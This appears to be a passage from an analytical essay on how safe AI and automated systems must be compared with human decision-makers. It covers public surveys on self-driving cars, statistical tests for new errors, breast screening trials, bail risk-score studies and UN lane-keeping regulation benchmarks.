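The first study was a representative survey of 1,745 people. Half said what share of the average driver's accidents a self-driving car would have to avoid before they would ride in it, and the other half said the same for an Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. Everyone also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if all Americans drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted a safer car.

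This survey is weaker evidence than it looks for Shariff and colleagues' conclusion that people vastly overestimate their own safety. In the earlier example of 100 drivers, the 80 ordinary ones have half the mean number of crashes, so all 80 could truthfully say that crashes would halve if everyone drove as they do. The answer scale also didn't let people say they were worse than average.

A second survey, of 896 people, avoided both problems by asking respondents what share of American drivers they were safer than. Accurate answers from a representative sample would average about 50%. The actual average was 72%, so people do overrate themselves.

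In the third study, the researchers told half of 1,925 online workers about the better-than-average effect, using driving safety as one of the examples. Those who were told rated themselves safer than 61% of drivers on average, compared with 73% among those who were not. They also demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars were nearly the same as the other group's, and the small difference could be due to chance. Overall, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers before they would ride in it, but a human driver to be safer than 68%. People who overrate their own driving may therefore also demand more of machines, but the overrating may not cause most of that demand.

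### British surveys and workshops

The baseline in more recent British surveys is the careful and competent driver, the standard in British law. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports a December 2024 survey of a representative sample of 1,000 people by the consultancy DG Cities.

| Safety of the vehicle compared with a careful and competent driver | Willing to use it |
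|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

Much smaller improvements are enough for people to support allowing the vehicles on the roads. In a second DG Cities survey, in February 2025, almost twice as many people would support their widespread introduction if it cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% as would if it left them unchanged. According to Electronic Specifier's *Drivers lack proper ADAS understanding with new purchases*, DG Cities found that even a 5% cut raised support from under half to nearly three-quarters. Many people seem to accept something close to the average standard when asked about total casualties, but want more when asked about their own journey. Nees's respondents wanted more in both cases, perhaps because Nees asked them to compare the car's driving with their own.

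eDriving's *13% of US drivers would trust riding in self-driving vehicles* reports that 53% of drivers surveyed in 2025 by the motoring organisation AAA would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. The survey shows how wary people are, but not what level of safety would change their minds.

The fullest account of people's reasons is the British Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), released in June. Researchers held six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk with 84 people, 45 in groups for drivers and 39 in groups for non-drivers. Participants heard from an expert, saw casualty figures and discussed how automated vehicles should behave. The sample is too small to represent the country, but participants had far more time to think than survey respondents do.

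Most workshop participants rejected the average driver as too low a standard. One said that the purpose was to reduce deaths, so "it's got to be the best". Before the workshops, 33 of 87 people thought the careful and competent driver was a reasonable benchmark. Afterwards, 61 of 84 did. The facilitators' explanation probably contributed to this rise. They used a graph to show that such a driver is much better than average, and participants accepted the benchmark only once they understood this. In an earlier UK Government consultation, nobody who opposed the standard called it too strict.

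Participants also discussed descriptions of road incidents. They rarely found the incidents excusable, and said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. Their reasoning resembles the strict-subset criterion because it judges each crash by what a human would have done. But it assumes a human who hardly ever crashes, and the fewer errors the human makes, the fewer the machine may make. If the human made none, no machine could meet the criterion, because there would be no human errors to remove.

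None of the activities asked directly about mistakes that a person would not make. Participants talked more about human weaknesses that a machine should not have, such as stress and poor decisions under pressure. Some expected a machine to do things they would not expect of a person, such as responding correctly to a partly hidden road sign. A few brought up failures peculiar to machines. Rural drivers asked what would happen if the software became corrupted or the connection dropped, and rural non-drivers did not want cars to overreact to birds. One person in Leicester argued that machines should get the same leniency as people, since nobody bans all human drivers after one accident.

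### Misses that a person would not make

An experiment on automatic trains tested whether people judge an error more harshly when a human would easily have avoided it. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed 33 people 48 sequences of ten images, each with people on or near railway tracks. Red highlights marked everyone an AI had supposedly detected, but Müller had placed the highlights by hand. In some sequences the AI missed someone who was hard to see, such as a person partly hidden by a tree, and in others it missed someone in plain sight. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

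The average rating was 95.0 when the AI detected everyone, 66.2 when it missed someone who was hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed someone obvious. Missing someone hard to see therefore lowered the rating by 28.8 points, more than twice the further drop of 12.3 points when the missed person was obvious. Even when the missed person was barely visible, the rating was only about 70.

The danger to the missed person mattered more. When the AI failed to detect someone who was hard to see, its rating averaged 36.3 if the person was on the tracks close to the train and 81.9 if they were far away and out of its path. An instruction video had told participants that the AI could not judge danger and only had to detect people, but they still rated it lower when the person it missed was in danger. This makes sense for a person on the tracks, because a miss there could be fatal.

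After an obvious miss, participants also rated the whole sequence lower (53.9) than the average of their ratings for its ten images (69.0). Missing someone in three images of a sequence lowered the rating about as much as missing them in all ten. This may partly reflect differences between the scenes, but it suggests that a good average does little to make up for a few bad failures.

Müller also cites a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues, who found that people distrust a detection system and underestimate its reliability when it fails on images they find easy. Judging a human colleague this way is reasonable, since someone who misses easy cases will usually miss harder ones too. But it can mislead people about a machine, which may fail on a few easy images and still do very well on hard ones.

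### Support for the strict-subset criterion

The closest evidence that the public prefers to avoid new errors comes from a study of vaccines. According to Shariff and colleagues, Koehler and Gershoff (2003) offered people a choice between a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working and one with a 1% chance of not working plus a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Participants were willing to choose the first. Among 10,000 people, that choice leaves 100 more unprotected to prevent the vaccine from harming one. Koehler and Gershoff call this betrayal aversion, an especially strong dislike of harm from something that is supposed to protect us. They also found that people awarded higher damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator.

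A self-driving car sold as a safety improvement could provoke the same reaction when it kills someone. People seem to give new errors extra weight, but the other results suggest that they would not reject a machine over a single one. Müller's participants cared more about danger than about whether a person would have seen the victim, and a small cut in total casualties was enough to persuade many of DG Cities' respondents.

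A better test would have people choose between the two machines from the earlier example. One makes 100 errors, 95 of which the human would not make, and the other makes 400, all of which the human also makes. Someone would support the strict-subset criterion only if they chose the second machine and kept that choice after learning that it meant 300 more errors.

### Whether public demand should set the standard

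People who face a risk have a claim to help decide how large it may be, and that claim is strongest when they cannot refuse the machine. A nervous passenger can take another taxi, but a pedestrian cannot choose what drives past her, and someone applying for benefits cannot choose who decides her application. Many of the survey questions were about whether people would ride. The answers help a company predict how many customers it will have, but they are a weak reason to deny the service to people who want it.

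Another argument for following public demand is practical, since a machine that few people use prevents few errors. Suppose self-driving cars are 10% safer than average, and only the 11% of people who told Shariff and colleagues that they would ride in one do so. If those people drive as far and as safely as everyone else, switching cuts crashes by 1.1%. Liu and colleagues add that under a lenient rule, people might reject self-driving cars altogether, because they react more strongly to crashes involving them. But they accept that requiring the cars to be four to five times as safe would keep them from getting the experience on real roads that they need to improve. Reluctance may also fade. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of passengers who were apprehensive at first but soon felt comfortable.

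The main argument against using surveys to set the standard is that people's demands rest partly on mistakes. Besides overrating their own driving, people underestimate the harm human drivers do. In the DG Cities survey of December 2024, 92% of respondents guessed too low when asked how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. Their average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. Someone who thinks the roads are less than half as dangerous as they are will also underestimate how much harm a safer machine could prevent.

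Correcting these mistakes would probably lower some demands, but not as far as the average standard. Suppose each of the 100 drivers in the earlier example knows her own record exactly. The machine, with three crashes per million miles, is worse than 90 of them, and each of those 90 would be right to refuse to let it drive in her place. So a well-informed majority would still ask for a machine about as safe as a careful and competent driver. They would have much less reason to oppose letting the three-crash machine replace the ten worst drivers, who each have 23 crashes per million miles and endanger everyone else as well.

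Some non-drivers were among the most demanding people in the British workshops. In Stirling, some wanted automated vehicles to be better than the top 5% of drivers, although others in the group disagreed. The non-drivers who wanted this have no driving of their own to overrate, so their wish for a machine that avoids the crashes a careful person would avoid does not depend on an inflated view of their own skill.

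In Shariff and colleagues' third study, people still demanded more safety from machines than from human drivers after an attempt to correct how they rated their own driving. The correction was incomplete, since participants still placed themselves above 61% of drivers. But some extra margin is reasonable. In Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what’s safe enough?*, Koopman suggests that self-driving cars should be about ten times safer than the average human before approval, because simulations and limited road tests may miss rare situations. This risk justifies a large margin for a new vehicle with little time on the road, and a smaller one as evidence from real traffic accumulates.

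The demand that machines make no mistakes is harder to defend. Some of the rural Norfolk drivers who made this demand acknowledged that no car can eliminate every risk while it shares the road with people. A regulator who waited for a risk-free car would have to accept the harms of delay indefinitely.

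## What it takes to prove that a system meets a standard

In the example of the 10,000 cases, we know which ones the human and the machine got wrong. A hospital or regulator has to estimate this from a sample, and the sample size needed depends heavily on the standard. A few hundred cases can show that a machine with an error rate of 1% makes fewer errors than a human with a rate of 5%, but tens of thousands may not be enough to show that the machine makes almost no errors the human would have avoided.

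### Comparing two error rates

Suppose a hospital gives one random set of cases to the human and another to the machine. If *p* is the human's error rate and *q* is the machine's, each of them has to decide about this many cases:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The usual value of *z*₁ is 1.96, which keeps the chance of finding a difference where none exists at 5%. Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 5% and 1%, *n* is 7.84 × 0.0574 / 0.0016, or about 280. In a sample of that size, the human would make about 14 errors and the machine about three. The formula is only approximate with so few errors, so a cautious hospital would use somewhat more cases.

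The number of cases needed rises steeply as the gap between the two error rates narrows. If the machine's error rate were 4% instead of 1%, the human and the machine would each have to decide about 6,700 cases.

The table applies the same calculation to the other standards, again with a machine error rate of 1%. It assumes that a careful and competent person would get 2% of cases wrong and that the group-wise standard covers ten equally sized groups with the same error rates.

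| What the hospital wants to show | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer errors than the average human | 280 each |
| Less than half the average human's error rate | 760 each |
| Fewer errors than a careful and competent person | 2,300 each |
| Fewer errors than the human in each of ten groups | 5,700 each |
| New errors in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases | 30,000 decided by both, with no new error |
| No new errors at all | No number is enough |

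The figure for ten groups is about twenty times 280 because the machine has to pass ten separate tests. If it had only an 80% chance of passing each, it would fail at least one about nine times out of ten.

### The rule of three

The figure of 30,000 comes from the rule of three, which gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a sample with no errors. It follows in four steps:

1. Let *r* be the true rate of new errors. The chance that a case contains no new error is 1 − *r*, so the chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.
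2. We rule out any rate that would give a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left satisfies (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*. So *n* × *r* is about 3, and *n* is about 3/*r*.

To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the human and the machine must decide the same 30,000 cases, and someone must check their answers. If there are only two possible answers, checking the disagreements is enough to find every new error, because the human and the machine disagree whenever one is right and the other is wrong. A machine that removed errors at the rate in the example and added none would disagree with the human in about 1,200 of the 30,000 cases.

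A machine that meets the standard can still fail the test. If its true rate of new errors is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without a new error. If it makes one, the hospital would need about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim.

No finite sample can show that the rate of new errors is zero. Three million cases without a new error would still be compatible with a rate of one in a million. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles the cases the machine will meet later. A random sample of 30,000 patients has about a 74% chance of including nobody with a condition that affects one person in 100,000, so the machine could misread every such patient without the test revealing it.

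This approach tests the criterion for actual decisions. If we compare chances of error instead, we need to know how often humans get each case wrong, and one human reading per case is not enough to estimate that. Suppose a machine always misreads a certain scan. One correct human reading is enough to show that the machine fails the criterion, but a hundred wrong human readings would not prove that it passes on that scan, because the next human could still have up to a 3% chance of being right.

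### Paired comparison and McNemar's test

When the human and the machine decide the same cases, researchers usually compare their error rates with McNemar's test. It uses only the number of new errors, *b*, and the number of removed errors, *c*:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the two had the same error rate, a case that only one of them got wrong would be equally likely to be a new error or a removed one. The result would then exceed 3.84 by chance only about 5% of the time. The formula leaves out cases that both got right or both got wrong, because they don't show which of the two is better.

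In the example, a machine that makes 40 new errors and removes 440 scores 400² / 480, or 333. A machine that makes 95 new errors and removes 495 scores 271. Both scores are overwhelming evidence that the machine makes fewer errors than the human, although 95% of the second machine's errors are new. A significant result is therefore evidence that a machine meets the average standard, but not that it meets the strict-subset criterion. Checking the criterion requires the value of *b*, which a study may leave out if it publishes only the two error rates and the test result.

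Pairing also reduces the number of cases needed, because the human and the machine decide the same cases, so neither can get a harder set by chance. If the machine removes 440 errors and adds 40 new ones per 10,000 cases, a paired study needs about 230 cases to show that the machine is better, compared with 280 for each side in an unpaired study.

Researchers can gather paired evidence without putting an untested system in charge. In the GEMINI breast screening study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram and a third settled their disagreements, all without seeing the AI's output. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI had flagged her for recall, two or three senior readers looked again with the AI's marks on the image. This can reveal cancers that the ordinary readers missed, but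 the senior readers may dismiss a real cancer, and the error then stays hidden until the woman is diagnosed some other way.

### Non-inferiority trials

A hospital may accept an AI system that is no worse than its staff, particularly if the system is cheaper or faster. Failing to find a difference does not prove that the system is no worse, because a small enough study will rarely detect a difference even if one exists. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers therefore start by assuming that the new method is worse by at least a stated margin, and must use the data to rule that out.

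The largest recent example in breast screening is the Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings.

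| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial succeeded because the upper limit, 1.18, was below the 1.20 allowed by its 20% margin. It did not establish the fall reported in AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, because the confidence interval includes 1 and the fall could be due to chance. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

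The trial tested AI as an aid to radiologists, not as a replacement for them. According to AusDoc, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read those scored 9 or lower while two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. It took over much of the second reader's work, but a person still read every mammogram, so the trial cannot show what would happen if the AI cleared women without a radiologist.

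The trial also cannot count new errors, because each woman was in only one of the two groups and nobody knows whether the other method would have found her cancer. The group with the lower rate of interval cancers could still include some women whose cancers two radiologists would have caught. Randomisation makes the comparison of the two rates fair, but finding new errors requires using both methods on the same women.

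The researchers normally set the margin in the trial's protocol, before they see any results. That prevents them from adjusting it to fit the data, but it doesn't show that the margin is acceptable. At the standard rate of 1.76 per 1,000, a 20% margin allows up to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The people who run the programme and the women who use it should have as much say as statisticians in whether saving radiologists' time justifies that increase.

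Another study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, chose a margin of 5% when it compared Google's system with the first reader on 115,973 British mammograms. The AI's sensitivity was clearly better, at 54.1% against the reader's 43.7%. Its specificity was lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%, but the difference was within the margin. The AI therefore counted as "no worse" on false alarms, even though it would raise about nine more for every 1,000 women without cancer.

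### The tender-evaluation safety case

Public offices often have nothing like a biopsy or a later event to show whether a decision was right. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of two officials who score companies' bids for government contracts. A bid has no correct score, so the safety case relies on how often the two reviewers' scores are inconsistent.

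Lee and colleagues prepared 200 synthetic bids. Pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and human-AI pairs were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. Because 2.8% was below both the rate for human pairs and a 5% limit set in advance, they concluded that the AI could safely replace part of the human review.

This evidence is weak. If the percentages are shares of the 200 bids, each represents about six bids, and they differ by less than one bid. An exact calculation would then put the highest plausible rate for the AI pairs slightly above 5%, although the researchers' statistical test put it below. The limit is also lenient, because a rate of 4.9% would have passed even though it is over 60% higher than the rate for two humans.

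Even a much larger study of this kind would measure agreement rather than accuracy. An AI that corrected its colleague's mistakes would look less consistent than one that repeated them. The case supports the claim that adding the AI did not noticeably increase disputes between reviewers, but it cannot show that the AI made fewer errors, let alone that none of its errors were new. A human also continued to review every bid, as in the Swedish screening trial.

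### Miles needed to compare death rates

Deaths on the road have a clear definition, but they are so rare that a comparison takes enormous distances. The best-known calculation comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), which used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose self-driving cars are really 20% safer, with a rate of 0.872. The number of miles needed to show that they are safer is:

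*n* = λ₁ × [(*z*₁ + *z*₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

Here λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ is the machine's. Kalra and Paddock set *z*₁ to 1.645, for 95% confidence in a one-sided test for improvement, and *z*₂ to 0.842, for 80% power. The result is about 11.3 billion miles. The table gives their results for this and other claims, with the expected number of deaths over each distance.

| Claim about the cars' death rate | Expected deaths | Miles |
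|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if nobody dies | 0 | 275 million |
| An estimate accurate to within 20% | 96 | 8.8 billion |
| Lower, if the cars are 20% safer (50% power) | 43 | 5 billion |
| Lower, if the cars are 20% safer (80% power) | 99 | 11.3 billion |
| Lower, if the cars are 5% safer (80% power) | About 2,200 | 215 billion |

The figure of 275 million is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

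In 2016 the researchers imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would have needed 518 years to cover 11.3 billion miles. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's fleet was driving in autumn 2025, it would still take 109 years. If the cars have 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, however, the formula gives a distance of only about 180 million miles.

That last figure is too optimistic. The formula uses a normal approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommended only for more than 30 events, and fewer than one death would be expected over that distance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised their model, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for using the approximation with small numbers of crashes. An exact calculation for cars that are 80% safer gives about 580 million miles, which Waymo's fleet could drive in less than six years at its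 2025 pace.

The calculation also treats the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Allowing for this uncertainty would require more miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to detect a change in their rate. Kalra and Paddock estimated that detecting a 20% reduction in reported injuries would take 161 million miles, and Waymo has already driven more than that.

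Schneier's December 2025 blog post *AI vs. Human Drivers* describes two opposing views on what to do in the meantime. A neurosurgeon argued in the New York Times that driverless cars work well enough to be treated like a drug with overwhelming benefits, for which doctors end the trial early and offer the drug to everyone. A co-author of a book on self-driving cars replied that a drug trial with so many deaths would have been halted. But researchers judge a drug trial by comparing deaths with and without the drug, so the number of deaths in self-driving cars does not by itself show that the cars should be stopped. The better reason for caution is that pedestrians, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part.

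### Missing outcomes and the bail studies

In bail cases, a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have offended if released. If a machine would have released that defendant, nobody can say whether the machine or the judge was wrong. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and collecting more cases of the same kind doesn't solve it.

Researchers can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. One way to address this is to compare strict and lenient judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did (2018). Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges, whose defendants are similar, release 80. Researchers can see how all 90 behaved, so they can have an algorithm pick the ten riskiest and treat those ten as detained. They then compare crimes among the remaining 80 with crimes among the 80 whom the strict judges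 released. If the algorithm's 80 commit fewer crimes, it has chosen better than the strict judges at the same rate of detention. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm did better than the judges on this kind of test.

The method can only make lenient judges stricter, so it provides no evidence about the ten defendants whom even those judges detained. If the algorithm would release one of them and he would go on to commit a crime, that would be a new error, but nobody can observe it because he was detained. The comparison can therefore support the average standard but cannot establish the strict-subset criterion.

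In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) instead used randomisation, in the field trial of risk scores mentioned at the start. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the trial took place, either release an arrested person on a signature or demand cash bail. A risk score recommends one or the other, and the researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the score. They counted release on a signature as an error if the person then missed court or committed a crime, and cash bail as an error if the person would have done neither after release on a signature.

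The researchers cannot count needless demands for cash bail directly, but they can compare how many there were with and without the score. Random assignment makes the share of people who would have behaved well about the same in both groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Of the people released on a signature, 560 behave well when the judge has no score and 540 when the judge has one. The judges with the score must then have needlessly demanded cash from about 20 more people, whatever the total number who would have behaved well. The researchers used this comparison to find that the score did not significantly change the judges' error rate.

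The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results it could have had. Among the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the score, the two disagreed in 284:

- In 195 cases, the score recommended cash bail and the judge required only a signature, so the outcome is known.
- In 89 cases, the score recommended a signature and the judge demanded cash, so nobody knows what would have happened.

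Even if the score was right in all 89, the most favourable assumption, it would match the judges only if at least 53 of the other 195 people (27%) had gone on to commit a violent crime. Only about 5% of people in the whole trial did. This simplified calculation shows how the score can be shown to do worse than the judges even though many outcomes are missing. The published analysis also uses information from the other half of the trial to narrow the range, and finds that the score alone made significantly more errors about violent crime, mostly needless cash bail.

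The same approach works for any system that can make recommendations on the old cases. When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied it to a large language model, the model alone also did worse than the judges. Their 2024 paper used interim data from one county, and a newer model might do better. The result also depends on counting both kinds of error equally, so someone who thinks a violent crime is many times as bad as needless cash bail could still prefer the harsher score.

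### After the human stops deciding

A hospital that has replaced its human readers with an AI system can still count the cancers its patients develop later and compare the rate with the one from before the change. It can therefore monitor whether the system meets the average standard, although the old human rate becomes less relevant as patients, equipment and treatment change. It can no longer count the errors that its human readers would not have made, because they no longer make decisions to compare with the system's.

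To keep counting new errors, the hospital has to give some cases to both the human and the machine. It should choose these cases at random, because a sample of difficult-looking scans would miss errors on easy ones. The human should also decide before seeing the machine's answer, since someone who sees it first may just agree. Suppose a group of hospitals reads 300,000 scans a year. To show each year that new errors remain below 1 in 10,000, it would have to keep people reading 30,000 of those scans, a tenth of the original work, and find no new errors.

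A smaller audit can still catch common faults, but slowly. If people re-read 1% of the scans and a fault causes a new error in one scan in 1,000, the audit will find about three such errors a year. On average, it will find the first after four months, when about 100 patients will already have received a wrong result. The readers also need enough practice to stay as good as the people the machine replaced, or they will start to make the same new errors and the audit will miss them.

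The conditions a system works in can change even while its software stays the same. When researchers in the British study tried Google's system on live cases at 12 sites, those cases differed enough from the earlier test cases that the system needed a new threshold. The AI did not influence patients' care during this trial, so the hospitals could discover the problem before relying on it.

Each software update also requires new evidence that the system meets the standard, because even a more accurate model usually gets some cases wrong that its predecessor got right. Lee and colleagues note that many organisations build on models that other companies own and may change without notice. They propose that a safety case should show after each update that the system has not become significantly worse than the previous version. A small test could easily miss such a decline. If an update doubled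 the error rate from 1% to 2%, it would cause about six errors in 300 cases instead of three, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Small losses can also accumulate. If each of five updates raises the error rate by 5% and passes because the change is too small to detect, the final version makes 28% more errors than the original. It would prevent this to compare every version with the original human baseline and require proof that its error rate is within a fixed margin of that baseline.

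The hospital can test each updated model on stored cases for which it already has a human decision and a correct answer, instead of collecting 30,000 new cases each time. This takes little time and directly identifies the new errors on those cases. But a developer who sees the same cases repeatedly may tune the model to them, and an old archive will contain no examples of a new disease or scanner. The hospital therefore needs to keep adding fresh cases to the archive, which it can do only if people continue to decide some cases.

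## Standards between the average and the strict subset

A regulator who wants something between the average standard and the strict-subset criterion can limit where new errors fall, forbid only certain avoidable ones, cap their number, or let the machine decide only some of the cases.

### No worse within any group

The group-wise standard requires the machine to do at least as well as the human in each named group of people or type of case, so fewer errors in one group can't make up for more in another. Within a group, the machine may make errors the human wouldn't, as long as it avoids at least as many that the human would make.

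The earlier example of 1,000 people with a rare condition shows the difference.

| Group | Cases | Human errors | Machine errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the rare condition | 1,000 | 50 | 80 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 450 | 20 |

The machine meets the average standard, with 100 errors against the human's 500, but it does worse in the first group. If the human keeps the 1,000 cases in that group and the machine takes the rest, the total falls from 100 errors to 70. When a hospital can sort cases before anyone decides them, giving each group to whichever makes fewer errors there never raises the total. The standard then requires staff time and testing but adds no errors.

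Requiring that no group be made worse off can do far more harm when the groups cannot be separated. A robotaxi cannot hand over to a human driver just for the moments when a pedestrian is at risk. In Koopman and Widen's example, a vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, so keeping it off the road means 900 more deaths overall.

The group-wise standard is also mathematically related to the strict-subset criterion. Let *m* be the number of errors the machine makes in a group, *h* the number the human makes in the same group, and *w* the weight of each error there, which cannot be negative and is the same for every member of the group. The machine meets the standard if *m* ≤ *h* in every group. By the same argument as for single cases, this is true exactly when the machine's weighted total, the sum of *w* × *m* over all groups, is no higher than the human's for every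 choice of weights.

If everyone is in one group, the group-wise standard is the average standard with ties allowed. If each case is its own group, *m* and *h* can only be 0 or 1, and the standard forbids only the combination *m* = 1 and *h* = 0, which is a new error. It then matches the strict-subset criterion, except that the criterion also requires at least one error to be removed.

Splitting a group can only make the test harder to pass. Suppose the machine makes 20 errors on 1,000 children and the human makes 50, so the machine passes. If 100 of the children were born prematurely, and the machine makes 10 errors on them and the human makes 5, the machine fails once they count as a separate group.

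### Who chooses the groups

A manufacturer that chooses the groups can make them broad enough for its machine to pass. Naming the groups before the test doesn't prevent this, but it does stop a critic from defining a group to fit the victims after seeing the results.

Making the groups very small does not solve the problem. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as being over 65 or having diabetes, divide people into 1,024 groups. If 10,000 cases are spread evenly, each group has about ten. A human with a 5% error rate would make no errors in about 60% of these groups, and a single error in any of those would make the machine fail. A machine with a true error rate of 1% in every group would do worse than the human in about 60 groups by chance.

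There must be a moral reason for choosing each group, and each group must contain enough cases. Lawmakers can name the groups that most need protection, doctors and engineers can name the types of case where they expect trouble, and the people affected can point out groups that the others have missed.

UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping leaves much of the choice of groups to the manufacturer. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020). The text from UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, requires a manufacturer to show that its system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any "safety relevant" scenario. The scenario requirement is a group-wise standard whose groups are traffic situations. The manufacturer identifies the scenarios, and the approval authority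 checks how it selected them. Grouping by situation would not necessarily protect children, since a car could become safer for adults in a given situation but more dangerous for children.

### Crashes that a careful driver would have avoided

The same regulation comes close to a case-by-case test. Its third annex covers three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, and the car ahead brakes suddenly. If a simulated competent and careful driver would have avoided a crash, the crash counts as preventable and the automated car must avoid it too.

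The annex offers two models of this driver. The first can only brake. When another car cuts in, it responds as follows:

1. It notices a risk when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk. There is a danger if the cars would collide within two seconds at their present speeds.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before it starts to brake.
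4. Its braking reaches 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, after a further 0.6 seconds.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car doing a steady 40 km/h moves into its lane. The gap closes at 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second. If the simulated driver were at the wheel, the gap would shrink like this:

| Stage | Time | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risk | 0.40 s | 2.2 m |
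| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

If the gap is 11 metres when the other car crosses the 0.375-metre threshold, the simulated driver slows to the other car's speed with a metre left between them. The crash is preventable, so the automated car has to avoid it. If the gap is eight metres, the simulated driver hits the other car at a relative speed of about 18 km/h, so the crash counts as unpreventable.

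A machine that started to brake after 0.5 seconds instead of 1.15 would need only 6.4 metres, and could also avoid the second crash. UNECE's text says that automated cars may be able to prevent some crashes that count as unpreventable for humans, but this test does not require them to, so the standard allows some crashes that a better machine could have avoided.

The main text sets its own conditions for some cut-ins. In the EU version reproduced by Lexploria, a legal database, two of the conditions are that the other car keeps its speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

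The test resembles the strict-subset criterion because the automated car may crash only in simulated situations where the simulated driver also crashes. It is much easier to apply, since the simulated driver always responds to the same situation in the same way and engineers can run it as often as they like. But it covers only three kinds of situation, so a car could pass and still make errors around a stopped school bus that a human driver would not. The simulated driver's errors also come from a formula, so the test depends on how well that formula represents human driving.

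In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. They reconstructed each one from video and radar recorded in American volunteers' cars, removed the driver's braking, and let each model brake instead. The first model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases where they had avoided a crash. A machine could pass the regulation's test and still crash in those three situations, making three errors that the drivers did not make.

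The second model brakes in proportion to the risk it predicts, at up to six metres per second squared. It generally braked much earlier than the real drivers, which Olleja and colleagues consider overly careful. The same crash may therefore count as avoidable under one model and unavoidable under the other, and the regulation allows guidance from either.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first model. The human had avoided a crash in all 38 cases, so the model could only match the humans or do worse. The sample also left out distracted drivers and those who steered away instead of braking. Even so, three crashes in 38 cases are a good reason to check a reference driver against real emergencies before using it to approve cars. The same applies to the newer Regulation No. 185, since under the draft guidance recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, no way of applying the careful-driver benchmark is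 presumed better than another.

### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo compares its cars with a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". This driver is never drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo says that no human driver is this consistently attentive, so NIEON is a stricter baseline than the average driver.

According to The Robot Report, NIEON's reaction time is measured from the moment another road user does something surprising, and it varies with how the situation develops. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that NIEON responds faster when the danger becomes clear quickly. Waymo can make the test harder or easier by shifting the response times, which is similar to choosing a faster or slower percentile of human drivers. A regulator who relied on such a test would need to know which percentile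 the company had chosen.

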